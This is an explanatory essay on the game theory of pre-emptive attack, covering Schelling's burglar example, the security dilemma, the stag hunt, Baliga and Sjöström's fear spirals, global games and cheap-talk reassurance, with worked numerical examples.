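# Mutual assurance of peaceful intent as a way to prevent pre-emptive attack

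## What is a pre-emptive attack, and what would an assurance have to change?

A pre-emptive attack is one that a side makes because it believes the other side is about to attack. The attacker may want nothing the victim has. It may prefer peace to every other outcome and strike only because it would rather attack first than be attacked first. Game theorists and scholars of international relations have studied the problem since the 1950s, often with nuclear-armed states in mind. The two sides could try to prevent such an attack by assuring each other that they mean no harm, but whether this helps depends on what is driving the decision to strike.

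The standard illustration comes from *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder means to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Whoever shot first would be defending himself against a man who would also have shot only in self-defence.

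Schelling had circulated his analysis two years earlier as *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the research institute RAND. His real concern was the Soviet Union and the United States, but the logic doesn't depend on weapons. Two business partners face the same payoffs if each could run off with the joint assets and each suspects that the other suspects him. Gang members under police pressure also face them, because they may kill a colleague to stop him from talking, and that danger gives him a strong reason to talk.

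### Greed, pre-emption and prevention

A burglar who came to kill, by contrast, attacks from greed, in the broad sense that he would rather have what an attack brings him than peace. A householder who puts down his gun only makes the attack easier. In a preventive attack, the attacker doesn't expect to be attacked now, but he expects to be weaker or in more danger later and would rather fight while the odds are good. People often use "pre-emptive" and "preventive" interchangeably because fear lies behind both. But someone who fears an imminent attack needs to know only what the other side is about to do, while a preventive attacker needs a believable promise about the next decade, which is much harder to give.

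An early version of this sorting appears in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which names three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes men invade for gain; "diffidence" (distrust), which makes them invade for safety; and glory, which makes them invade for reputation. Hobbes thought the most reasonable remedy for distrust was "anticipation", or mastering other people by force or trickery until nobody is left who could be a danger. Anticipation in this sense is closer to prevention than to pre-emption. Hobbes also saw that a few people who enjoy conquest can force everyone else to attack too, because those who would be content within modest bounds cannot survive for long on defence alone. He counted as war any period in which the readiness to fight is known and there is "no assurance to the contrary", even if nobody is fighting.

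A century later Rousseau, in *A Lasting Peace*, listed six motives princes have for going to war. Three of them are conquest, protection from attack and the weakening of a neighbour who has grown too powerful, which correspond to greed, pre-emption and prevention. Rousseau put much of the blame on fear. He argued that because no prince can be sure of avoiding war, each is anxious to begin it at a moment that suits him and to forestall a neighbour who would do the same. He concluded that many offensive wars are "unjust precautions" by which the attacker protects what he already has.

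The wider problem is now called the security dilemma, a term from the political scientist John Herz. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), Herz argued that in any society of groups with no authority above them, each group gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he wrote that historians looking back long after a war often find two sides that were each half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, and behind both a "terrible predicament". Herz thought statesmen had a better chance of overcoming their mutual suspicion than Butterfield did. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on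 Herz, Butterfield argued in a 1951 book that they had no prospect of doing so.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the dilemma in the way most later writers start from, which is that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. Bars on a window threaten only burglars, but a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade, whatever the British wanted it for. The security dilemma covers years of arming and counter-arming as well as the last hours of a crisis. Its most acute form is pre-emption, when attacking first looks like the safest precaution.

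### A game with two kinds of player

Schelling assigned payoffs to the burglar's predicament that can also be used to analyze pre-emptive attack in general. Two players, A and B, each choose once whether to attack or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets 1. If both attack, each gets 0. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 0.5 and the other gets −0.5.

Those are the values of a *benign* player, who prefers peace to attacking an unprepared opponent. A *hostile* player prefers the attack, valuing it at 1 and peace at 0.5. The table gives each player's own payoff.

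| | The other holds back | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Benign player holds back | 1 | −0.5 |
| Benign player attacks | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hostile player holds back | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hostile player attacks | 1 | 0 |

The first case is two benign players, who each do best by matching what the other does. If B holds back, A gets 1 by holding back and 0.5 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 0 by attacking and −0.5 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after another passage of Rousseau's, in which hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can slip away and catch a hare. The game has two equilibria, which are sets of strategies in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, given what each believes about the others. One is mutual peace, which is better for everybody, and the other is mutual attack, which is just as stable because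 a player who expects the other to strike would lose 0.5 by holding back alone.

If both players are hostile, each does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks. So both attack and both get 0, although peace would have given each of them 0.5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners who are questioned separately. Each can go free by accusing the other of a serious crime, unless the other accuses him too. Both accuse, and both receive heavy sentences. If one player is hostile and the other benign, the hostile one attacks regardless, and the benign one also attacks if it knows the other is hostile.

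Benign and hostile players both think mutual attack is bad and standing idle under attack is worse. They differ only in whether they prefer mutual peace or a one-sided attack on the other player. A benign player who is frightened therefore behaves exactly like a hostile one, so an attack doesn't reveal which kind of player made it. An assurance of benign intent is a claim that the speaker prefers peace to a one-sided attack.

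Game theorists call these sets of preferences *types*. Each player knows its own type but has to guess the other's. A's *mistrust*, q, is the probability it gives to B being hostile, and its *trust*, t, is 1 − q. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use a general version of this set-up. Each player gets 1 from peace and 0 from mutual attack. A lone attacker gets g (the first-strike gain), and its victim gets −l, where l is the second-strike loss. Between benign players, the game is a stag hunt whenever g is below 1 and l is above 0; in the table both are 0.5. They point out that q can be the true frequency of hostile players or a mere prejudice, and the analysis is the same as long as each side knows how much the other mistrusts it. Above a certain level of mistrust, peace is no longer an equilibrium.

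Assuming only two types is a simplification. Schelling used a looser quantity, the chance that a player attacks when the payoffs imply he should not. He left open whether the cause would be the player's irrationality, the other side's misjudgment of his values, or an attack launched by mistake. Telling an opponent about one's goals can help correct misjudged values but does little to prevent accidents.

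### What could remove the motive to strike

Jervis divides the routes to cooperation into changes in the payoffs and changes in what each side expects the other to do. An assurance might change A's beliefs about what B *wants* or about what B *will do*. Separately, the payoffs might change so that A would no longer gain by striking first.

Knowing what B wants is not enough to tell whether it will attack. A hostile B attacks whenever it would profit, but a benign B, which would rather not attack, may still do so. Jervis's example is France in 1799, whose government sought no new conquests and wanted only to protect the Republic and the gains it had already made. It attacked because it believed that only an offensive would protect them. Even perfect knowledge of French goals would not have made France's neighbours safer. They needed France to have some other way to feel secure.

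One side can also reassure another about its conduct without claiming good will. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev indicated during the Cuban missile crisis that he was willing to withdraw his missiles, he also stressed to President Kennedy that "we are of sound mind and understand perfectly well" that a Soviet attack on the United States could not succeed. Jervis reads this as an attempt to remove any reason for an American pre-emptive strike. To find it convincing, Kennedy only had to think the Soviet leaders were sane, even if he did not think they were benign.

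An assurance of benign intent from B directly changes what A believes about B's goals. It also changes what A expects B to do, provided that B has no reason to strike apart from its goals. Often B has another reason, which is that it fears A.

Changing the payoffs requires the least trust. If the table's payoff for holding back under attack rose from −0.5 to 0, a surprise attack would hurt its victim no more than open battle would. A benign player would then lose nothing by waiting, whatever it believed about the other side. Jervis makes the same point without numbers, arguing that a state that can survive the first blow can wait and see what the other does. Reducing the payoff for a lone attack from 0.5 to 0 would be less thorough, because a benign player who was sure of being attacked would still strike to avoid the −0.5.

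He also contrasts the armies and navies of Europe in 1914. The armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each side knew that the other believed it. At sea nobody believed that moving first gave such an advantage, because of submarines, mines and coastal fortifications, and when war broke out each navy prepared to defend itself. The comparison is loose, since fleets and armies differ in other ways too, but the mistrust between the governments was the same in both cases.

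Rousseau's own remedy was a European federation with an army stronger than any member's. No prince could then hope to gain by attacking, so none would need to fear attack. He did not expect anyone to adopt it because he had too low an opinion of kings and their ministers, as his translator C. E. Vaughan explains in Liberty Fund's *Rousseau on War* (1917). Schelling's remedy is more modest. A state can gain by paying to improve its rival's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

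### Why one-sided trust is not enough

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show why assuring only one side of the other's peaceful intent is not enough. Suppose A and B are both benign. Everyone knows this about A, but A puts the chance that B is hostile at 0.8. Even if a benign B would certainly hold back, A's expected payoff from holding back is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.2, while its expected payoff from attacking is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1. So A attacks. B trusts A's intentions, but it can make the same calculation, so it expects the attack and attacks too. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium, even though both want peace.

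Suppose A receives strong evidence about B that lowers its mistrust from 0.8 to 0.1, but B doesn't know this. B still expects A to strike and still plans to strike first. If A realises that B doesn't know, A has to attack anyway, even though it no longer believes B's goals are hostile. So A can safely hold back only if it believes both that B is benign and that B trusts A. The same is true for B.

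Jervis concludes that a state should convince its rival both that it plans to cooperate and that it *expects* cooperation in return. Governments that think their innocence is obvious tend to skip both steps. At the 1949 Senate hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was contemplating aggression, and cited the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody is chasing them. Officials who reason this way treat a rival's alarm as evidence of guilt, so they see no need to reassure anyone.

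The householder and the burglar have an advantage over governments because they are in the same room. Schelling thought that if they could talk and check each other's understanding, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would have any reason to cheat. His condition was that both must already see clearly how likely each of them is to *want* to shoot, which two armed strangers who meet in the dark don't know.

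## How can two peaceful sides end up attacking each other?

A benign player attacks only out of fear, and the payoffs determine how much fear it takes. Suppose A is benign and expects B to hold back if B is benign too. A's only worry is that B may be hostile, to which it gives probability q. If A holds back, it gets 1 against a benign B and −l against a hostile one. If A attacks, it gets g against a benign B and 0 against a hostile one. So holding back is at least as good as attacking when

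(1 − q) − ql ≥ (1 − q)g

or, rearranged,

q ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

The right-hand side is the mistrust cutoff, the highest probability of hostility at which holding back is at least as good for a benign player as attacking. In the running example, g and l are both 0.5, so the cutoff is 0.5. If q is 0.4, A expects a payoff of 0.4 from holding back and 0.3 from attacking, so it holds back. If q is 0.6, A expects 0.1 from holding back and 0.2 from attacking, so it attacks.

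The formula compares the losses from two mistakes. A player loses 1 − g by attacking a side that would have held back, and l by holding back against a side that attacks. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, who derive the cutoff, point out that it falls when either g or l rises. If l rose from 0.5 to 1.5, a benign player would attack once it thought there was more than a one in four chance that the other side was hostile. If g rose to 0.9 instead, the cutoff would be one in six. A more valuable peace raises the cutoff. If peace were worth 2 and nothing else changed, the cutoff would be three quarters.

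Mistrust can outlast its causes by generations. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the economists Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, who found that Africans from ethnic groups that slave traders raided heavily are less trusting today. That research is about trust in people generally, so it is only a rough guide to q. Still, it suggests that some pairs of neighbours start much closer to the cutoff than others.

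### Low mistrust does not guarantee peace

The calculation above assumed that a benign B would hold back. But mutual attack is the other equilibrium of the stag hunt at every level of mistrust, including zero.

A needs to know the chance that B will attack for any reason. In the running example, A can hold back only if that chance is at most one half. A's mistrust of B sets a minimum for that chance, and the expectation that even a benign B will strike can raise it to 1.

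The economist Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates this with two islands whose inhabitants meet in pairs every day and choose whether to be friendly or aggressive. Two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive ones get 20 each. If only one is aggressive, he gets 40 and the other gets nothing. People on one island expect friendliness and get 50 a day, while people on the other expect aggression and get 20. The islanders want the same things and are equally rational, but anyone on the second island who tried being friendly would get nothing instead of 20. Myerson thinks that only someone the islanders recognise as a leader could shift them all at once, but hostile governments rarely recognise the same leader.

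Diplomats can exploit such expectations to start a war. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, recall Thucydides' account of how the Peloponnesian War began. Corcyra, a city in a local conflict with Sparta's ally Corinth, asked Athens for help. Its envoys argued that Sparta was going to fight Athens anyway, so the Athenians should act first. Corinthian envoys meanwhile scolded the Spartans for waiting to be invaded. This kind of argument can lead listeners who believe it to attack, even if they would much rather have stayed at peace.

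### Schelling's game with known risks

Schelling suspected that the two sides' fears might also reinforce each other. Each side might start with only a modest temptation to strike, too weak to cause an attack on its own, but that temptation might grow with each round of "He thinks we think he thinks we think". He wanted to know whether this could happen to rational players.

His first idea was to list a series of probabilities: the chance that the other side really prefers to attack, the chance that it thinks I really prefer to attack, the chance that it thinks I think it really prefers to attack, and so on. He gave this up because each probability is a separate guess, unconnected to the others, and the series continues only as long as the player has the stamina to keep guessing.

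So he replaced the chain with two numbers, one for each player, giving the chance that the player will attack even after deciding to hold back. Both players know both numbers. He also assumed that if both can see that mutual restraint is best for each of them, they will choose it. This assumption rules out mutual attacks that happen only because each player expects the other to attack, so any remaining attack must come from these risks.

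The two risks change the payoff from each choice. Suppose each player has a 0.2 chance of an unprovoked attack and both decide to hold back. They stay at peace with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. One-sided attacks in either direction are equally likely, so their payoffs cancel, and mutual attack is worth 0. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.64 to each player instead of 1. The table gives Schelling's results for three pairs of risks, with each player's own payoff.

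| Risk of unprovoked attack | Player | Both choose to attack | Only this player chooses to attack | Only the other chooses to attack | Both choose to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 for each | Either | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B | A | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.14 |
| 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B | B | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 for each | Either | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.04 |

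When both risks are 0.2, mutual restraint is less attractive than before but still the best outcome for both players, so both choose restraint. When only B's risk is 0.8, A does better by attacking whatever B chooses. B would have accepted mutual restraint, which is worth 0.46 to it, but it can see that A will attack, so it attacks too. When both risks are 0.8, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both attack.

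The limit on each player's risk is 1 − h, where h is the amount a lone attacker gains and its victim loses. When h is 0.5, the limit is one half, the same as the mistrust cutoff. A makes the same calculation whether B might attack because it is hostile or because one of its officers misreads an order.

The two risks don't multiply each other, although Schelling had expected them to. If both are under the limit, nobody chooses to attack, and war is no more likely than an unprovoked attack. If either is over the limit, both players attack for certain, whatever the other risk is. The change is abrupt. Suppose A's risk stays at 0.2 while B's rises. Just before B's risk reaches one half, A can expect about 0.25 from mutual restraint and B about 0.55, but just after, both get nothing.

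He got the same answer from a version in which the players take turns, with each turn representing one more cycle of suspicion. Adding turns changes nothing as long as each player's total risk stays the same. If no player has a good enough reason to attack at the start, none ever chooses to.

Schelling imagined the householder and the burglar informally agreeing not to shoot. This agreement works only when the risks are below the limit. When both risks are 0.8, each player would gain by breaking the agreement, so they would need some way to enforce it.

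In a footnote, Schelling shows how a player can gain from giving up an advantage. Suppose A's risk is 0.2 and B's is 0.6. B's risk is above the cutoff of one half, so both attack and get nothing. If A loses its ability to take B by surprise, and B knows this, the value to A of a lone attack (g) falls from 0.5 to 0. Mutual restraint is worth 0.08 to A, more than it could get by attacking, so A holds back and B does too. The cutoff formula gives the same result, because lowering g to 0 raises the cutoff to two thirds, which is above B's risk. If B's risk were above two thirds, A would attack even without the advantage of surprise.

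Schelling could make fear compound only by dropping the assumption that each player picks the better option. If the householder shoots from nervousness, his nervousness and the burglar's increase each other, and a shot becomes more and more likely. Schelling also described a rational version, in which each side adjusts a fallible warning system. A third possibility was a committee whose members vote to attack at different levels of danger. As the danger grows, more of them vote to attack, which makes the committee more dangerous to the other side.

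### How fear spreads when costs are private

Something similar can happen to single decision-makers if neither knows how reluctant the other is to fight. The economists Baliga and Sjöström worked this out in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) for two governments deciding whether to acquire new weapons, and their later papers apply the same reasoning to attacks.

Each side has a cost of attacking, c, which only that side knows. The cost may reflect money, conscience, or the leader's other plans for the country's resources. In this game, both sides get 0 if neither attacks. A side that attacks loses c, but gains m if the other side holds back. A side that holds back while the other attacks loses d. A side whose cost is below m is hostile, since it would attack even a side it knew to be peaceful. A side whose cost is between m and d is benign. Any side whose cost is above d would hold back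 even if it knew the other would attack.

Every benign player now has its own tolerance for risk. A player with cost c holds back only if it thinks the chance of attack is at most (c − m) / (d − m). If m is 0.1 and d is 1, a player with a cost of 0.9 would hold back even if it thought the chance of attack was 88%, while one with a cost of 0.2 holds back only if it thinks the chance is 11% or less. A player with a cost just above 0.1 barely prefers peace, so it tolerates almost no risk.

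Suppose each side's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.9. Players with costs below 0.1 are hostile and make up one ninth, or about 11%, of possible opponents. Everybody therefore faces at least an 11% chance of attack, which is enough to make players with costs up to 0.2 attack as well. That raises the chance of attack to 22%, which makes players with costs up to 0.3 attack too. The cutoff keeps rising in steps of 0.1 until it reaches 0.9 and every possible player attacks.

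Each player can work through the steps of this argument alone, without anyone moving troops or learning anything new, and conclude that the other will attack. Mutual attack is the *only* equilibrium, even though 89% of possible players are benign and all players, including the hostile ones, would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

If costs instead range from 0 to 1.8, hostile players are half as common as before, at 5.6%. Fear of them makes players with costs up to 0.15 attack, which in turn makes players with costs up to 0.175 attack, and the cutoff keeps rising but never passes 0.2. In the end 11% of players attack. Half are hostile, and the other half are benign players who fear the hostile ones or each other.

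The two ranges differ in how many new attackers each step adds. In the narrow range, a band of costs 0.1 wide contains 11% of players, and an extra 11% chance of attack raises the cutoff by another 0.1, so the cutoff keeps rising at the same rate. In the wide range, the same band contains 5.6% of players and raises the cutoff by only 0.05. Each step is half the size of the one before, so the steps add up to 0.2. The wide range also includes players with costs above 1, who make up 44% of the total and never attack, however frightened they are. Small changes in the range have large effects near the boundary between these two outcomes. If costs ran from 0 to 1.1, 9% of players would be hostile and half would attack.

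Everybody can end up attacking even when hostile players are very rare. If m is 0.01 and costs again run from 0 to 0.9, just 1.1% of players are hostile. Fear of them makes players with slightly higher costs attack, which makes players with still higher costs attack, and so on until everybody does. This requires what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, which holds if a player with any given cost would want to attack when expecting everyone with a lower cost to attack. In symbols, F(c) × d must be at least c for every possible c, where F(c) is the chance that the other side's cost is below c.

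The condition fails if low costs are rare. If m is 0.1 again and the chance of a cost below c is (c/0.9)², most players have a high cost of attacking. About 1.2% are hostile, roughly as many as in the last example, but now there is an equilibrium in which only 1.6% attack. (Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, since no cost is above d.) So peace depends at least as much on the number of benign players who are *nearly* hostile as on the number of hostile ones. A government can't observe this distribution and can only guess at it from the behaviour of past leaders, some of whom attacked out of fear.

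Schelling's players avoid the spiral because they are all alike. In the running example, every benign player has a cutoff of one half, so an 11% chance of hostility is too low to make any of them attack, and no player is nervous enough to start the spiral. The same is true of any game with one hostile type and one benign type. Peace remains an equilibrium as long as mistrust is below the cutoff, and once it is above, every benign player attacks immediately.

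The spiral also needs doubt on both sides. In the earlier example, with costs between 0 and 0.9 and m at 0.1, everybody attacks. If B's cost becomes public knowledge and is 0.2 or more (a 78% chance), there is an equilibrium in which B holds back and A attacks only if it is hostile. B still faces an 11% chance of attack, but it can tolerate that risk, and every benign A knows this. A convincing assurance from one side can therefore be enough when the other side is unlikely to be hostile. It fails in cases like the one in the previous section, where A put the chance that B was hostile at 0.8.

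B also has to reveal more than its type. It has to show that it dislikes war enough to put up with some risk. An announcement that B is benign would rule out costs below 0.1, but B's cost could still be 0.11, and B could be about to panic.

*Causes of War*, a recent survey by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), ties the gain and the loss to the odds of winning. Two sides hold equal shares of something worth 1, and either can start a war for the whole of it. A side that attacks alone wins with a probability above one half, and war destroys some value for both. Here d is the amount by which a lone attacker's chance of winning exceeds one half, and m is d minus the damage from war. If a lone attacker wins 70% of the time and war destroys 0.19 of value for each side, then d is 0.2 and m is only 0.01. With private costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.195, about 5% of players are hostile and war is certain.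 A small reduction in the number of hostile players could not make peace an equilibrium again, but a small improvement in defences could. If the attacker's chance of winning fell below 69%, nobody would want to attack a peaceful opponent.

Baliga and Sjöström caution that their 2004 model may not apply to every war. If striking first brings a large enough advantage, most players will be hostile in the sense used here, and the problem becomes how to deter them.

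### When both sides are judging the same facts

So far, we have assumed that what one side would lose by attacking is unrelated to what the other would lose. That makes sense when the losses come from a leader's conscience or domestic troubles. But both sides may also care about the same facts, such as how much trade a war would destroy, and each may have its own slightly inaccurate estimate of them. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) calls games of this kind global games and shows that tiny errors in the estimates can determine which equilibrium the players end up in.

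Suppose both players have the payoffs of the running example, except that peace is worth v instead of 1. If both knew v exactly, and each knew that the other did, peace would be an equilibrium whenever v was at least 0.5. Suppose instead that each player has a private estimate of v with a small error, and holds back only if that estimate is above some threshold. A player whose estimate is at the threshold can't tell whether the other's is higher or lower, so it puts the chance that the other will attack at one half. It expects 0.5v − 0.25 from holding back and 0.25 from attacking, so holding back is worthwhile only if v is at least 1.

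A lower threshold wouldn't be stable. If both players tried to use 0.7, a player with an estimate of 0.7 would expect 0.1 from holding back and 0.25 from attacking, so it would attack. Players with slightly higher estimates would have to allow for that, and they would attack too, until the threshold had risen to 1. This would happen however small the errors were, so even if the estimates were accurate to a thousandth, two players who both knew that peace was worth about 0.9 would attack each other.

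Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, apply the same reasoning to two investors, each of whom wants to invest only if the other does. They attribute the result to a "grain of doubt". However precise the estimates are, some values of the unknown quantity would make one choice best regardless of what the other player did. In the example above, a player would attack if v were below 0.5, even if sure of the other's restraint. Players with estimates just above 0.5 worry about meeting somebody just below it, players with slightly higher estimates worry about meeting them, and so on.

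The equilibrium that survives is what game theorists call *risk-dominant*. In a symmetric game like this one, that means its action does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Peace is risk-dominant when g + l is less than 1, or equivalently, when the mistrust cutoff is above one half. In the running example, g + l is exactly 1, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

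In this example, it is also an equilibrium for both players to attack whatever their estimates, because no value of peace makes it wise to hold back against an opponent who is certain to attack. (Van Damme and Carlsson's theorem, which singles out one equilibrium, doesn't apply here because it requires each action to be clearly best for some values.) A threshold of 1 is the most peaceful outcome the players can sustain.

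An assurance of benign intent would not help these players much. When v is about 0.9 and the errors are tiny, each is already sure that the other prefers peace to a one-sided attack. They lack common knowledge of how each sees the situation. If they could read the value of peace from the same public report, each knowing that the other had read it too, peace would be possible at 0.9. Morris and Shin make a related point about financial markets, which seem to overreact when central bankers announce things that everybody knew, because traders learn from the announcement what other traders have heard.

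### What more weapons do

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) used global games to study why some weapons seem to keep the peace while others seem to destroy it. Their examples were nuclear weapons, which most people credit with preventing a direct clash in the Cold War, and semi-automatic rifles, which many blame for fuelling civil wars in Africa. In their game, two groups choose in every period whether to stay at peace or attack, and peace ends for good the first time either attacks.

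A group can have two motives for attacking its neighbour. The predatory motive is what it gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour, compared with lasting peace. The pre-emptive motive is what it gains by attacking a neighbour who is attacking anyway, compared with waiting to be hit. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive affects whether peace can last, but if each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate, both motives matter. For peace to last between two equally armed groups with such estimates, it must be worth more than F + W − S, where F is the payoff from attacking first, W the payoff when both attack together, and S the payoff from being hit first. If W is 0 and peace is worth 1, this means g + l must be less than 1, where g is the gain from attacking first (F) and l is the loss from being hit first (−S).

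More weapons on both sides make every kind of war worse. If the groups know exactly what peace is worth, the extra weapons can only help, because they lower F. If each group has only a private estimate of what peace is worth, the effect depends on who suffers most. The figures below are invented, and lasting peace is worth 1 throughout.

| Weapons on both sides | Attack first (F) | Attack together (W) | Hit first (S) | Peace must be worth more than |
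|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Rifles | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear weapons | −4.9 | −5 | −5.1 | −4.8 |

Rifles make war worse even for the side that starts it, but they make it so much worse for a side caught by surprise that neither group can risk waiting. A peace that would have lasted between groups with few weapons therefore breaks down. Nuclear weapons restore peace because they make war a catastrophe for both sides, whoever starts it.

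The reassuring half of this argument depends on Chassang and Padro i Miquel's assumption that, as stocks grow very large, being hit first becomes hardly any worse than attacking at the same time. That fits two countries whose missiles would survive a first strike, but not a country that could lose its whole arsenal in a surprise attack, which was the case that worried Schelling. For such a country S is far below W, and nuclear weapons would be at least as destabilising as the rifles in the table. The paper is also purely theoretical. The Cold War and the African civil wars prompted the question, but they can't settle it because they differed in many ways besides their weapons.

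Outside peacekeepers who arrive late have a similarly mixed effect. They make a predatory attack more tempting because they spare the aggressor a long, punishing war. But they also limit the damage to a group caught by surprise, which gives both groups less reason to strike first. According to Chassang and Padro i Miquel, the promise of late intervention does the most good where the victim of a surprise attack would fall further behind over time, but it may do harm where victims can soon hit back effectively.

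The most unexpected result is that unequal strength can help keep the peace. When the groups differ, peace can last if the product of what each would lose by a predatory attack is greater than the product of their pre-emptive gains. For example, two equal groups that would each lose 0.4 by attacking a peaceful neighbour and gain 0.5 by pre-empting an aggressive one will fight, because the products are 0.16 and 0.25. If one group were much stronger, it might lose only 0.2 by a predatory attack, while the weaker group would lose 0.9. Striking first would barely change the outcome, so each would gain only 0.1 by pre-empting. The products would then be 0.18 and 0.01, and peace could last. This is because a surprise attack by the weak group would do the strong group little harm and so gain the weak group little. But the weak group would still need enough weapons to make conquest unprofitable,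 because a neighbour that doesn't fear it may still attack for gain.

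## Can words alone reassure?

Two governments that would both rather live in peace could tell each other so. Game theorists call such messages *cheap talk* because sending them requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) explains why they might be useless. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) sets out his example, which is a stag hunt. In terms of attack, each player gets 9 if both hold back and 7 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 8 and the other gets 0.

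Suppose the players agree beforehand to hold back. A player who means to keep the agreement wants the other to keep it too, since this raises their own payoff from 0 to 9. A player who has already decided to attack also wants the other to hold back, since this raises their payoff from 7 to 8. Both would make the same promise, so Aumann concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

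The objection holds whenever g is above 0, as in the running example, because an attacker then does better against an unprepared opponent. Hostile players have the most to gain from a false promise.

The economist Joseph Farrell replied that the order of events matters. Aumann is right if a player chooses its move before its message, but a player that speaks before deciding, and expects to be believed, does best to keep its word, which earns 9 instead of 8. Experimental results are mixed. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found support for Aumann, while Charness found that talk worked well when it came before the decision. But Farrell's reply helps only a listener who is already fairly sure that the speaker is benign, because a hostile speaker who expects to be believed will attack.

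### Three groups and two messages

Baliga and Sjöström found a way around the objection in their game with private costs. They considered the case where every possible cost of attacking is less than d, the loss from holding back under attack, and where fear of a few hostile players would otherwise make everyone attack.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that players cannot reassure each other through a scheme in which those with low costs say "Hawk" and those with high costs say "Dove". A player who said Hawk would be admitting that it was likely to attack, and the listener would attack in self-defence. Low-cost players would therefore rather say Dove, unless that message led to war as well. Under any scheme of this kind, war is certain whatever the players say.

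Their solution depends on players wanting two things from a conversation. All of them want the other side to hold back, and some also want to know what it will do, so that they neither attack a peaceful neighbour nor wait for an aggressive one. Players who are neither hostile nor very reluctant to attack value this knowledge most. Hostile players have no use for it because they will attack anyway. Players who would lose a lot by attacking have little use for it, because they would hold back unless they were almost sure of being attacked.

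Baliga and Sjöström therefore divide players into three groups by cost. The *very tough* have the lowest costs and include all hostile players. The *fairly tough* come next, and the *peaceable* have the highest costs. The fairly tough say Hawk, and everybody else says Dove.

| Messages | Who sends them | What each side then does |
|---|---|---|
| Dove and Dove | Each side is peaceable or very tough | Peaceable players hold back, very tough players attack |
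| Hawk and Hawk | Both sides are fairly tough | Both hold back |
| Hawk and Dove | One side is fairly tough, the other is not | Both attack |

Two aggressive messages lead to peace because hostile players never say Hawk. When both players say it, each knows that the other is not hostile. When the messages differ, each side expects the other to attack, and attacking is the best reply because every cost is below d.

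No group gains by switching messages. Peaceable players are the most common, and by saying Dove they live in peace with each other. If one of them said Hawk, it would fight nearly everybody. A very tough player says Dove so that it can surprise the peaceable. If it said Hawk, only the fairly tough would leave themselves open to a surprise attack. A fairly tough player who said Dove would have to choose between holding back, which risks the loss d, and attacking everyone. By saying Hawk, it gets peace with others like itself and war with the rest, and nobody catches it unprepared.

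### Where the boundaries fall

Let V, H and P be the shares of players who are very tough, fairly tough and peaceable. Let cL be the cost at the boundary between the very tough and the fairly tough, and cH the cost at the boundary between the fairly tough and the peaceable. A player on a boundary must be indifferent between the two groups' strategies.

At cL, the choice is between saying Hawk and saying Dove with the intention of attacking. Hawk saves the cost of an attack if the other side is fairly tough too, and Dove wins m, the gain from a surprise attack, if the other side is peaceable. These must be equal:

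H × cL = P × m.

At cH, the choice is between saying Hawk and saying Dove sincerely. A player who says Hawk pays cH unless the other side is also fairly tough. A sincere Dove pays cH if the other side is fairly tough and loses d if it is very tough. So (1 − H) × cH = H × cH + V × d, or

(1 − 2H) × cH = V × d.

Suppose d is 1, m is 0.001 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Then V is cL/0.9, H is (cH − cL)/0.9 and P is 1 − cH/0.9. Solving gives a cL of about 0.0768 and a cH of about 0.0874, so 8.5% of players are very tough, 1.2% are fairly tough and 90.3% are peaceable. Without talk, two players drawn at random would both attack for certain. With talk, there is about an 82% chance that they stay at peace, a 15% chance that one surprises the other and a 3% chance that both attack.

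The fairly tough players, though few, make this possible by saying Hawk, which keeps them out of the group that says Dove. After two Doves, each side puts the chance of attack at 8.6%. A player needs a cost of at least 0.0872 to tolerate that risk, and the lowest cost among the peaceable is 0.0874. If players with costs just above 0.0768 had also said Dove, they would attack out of fear, which would frighten players with slightly higher costs, and the fear would spread to everyone.

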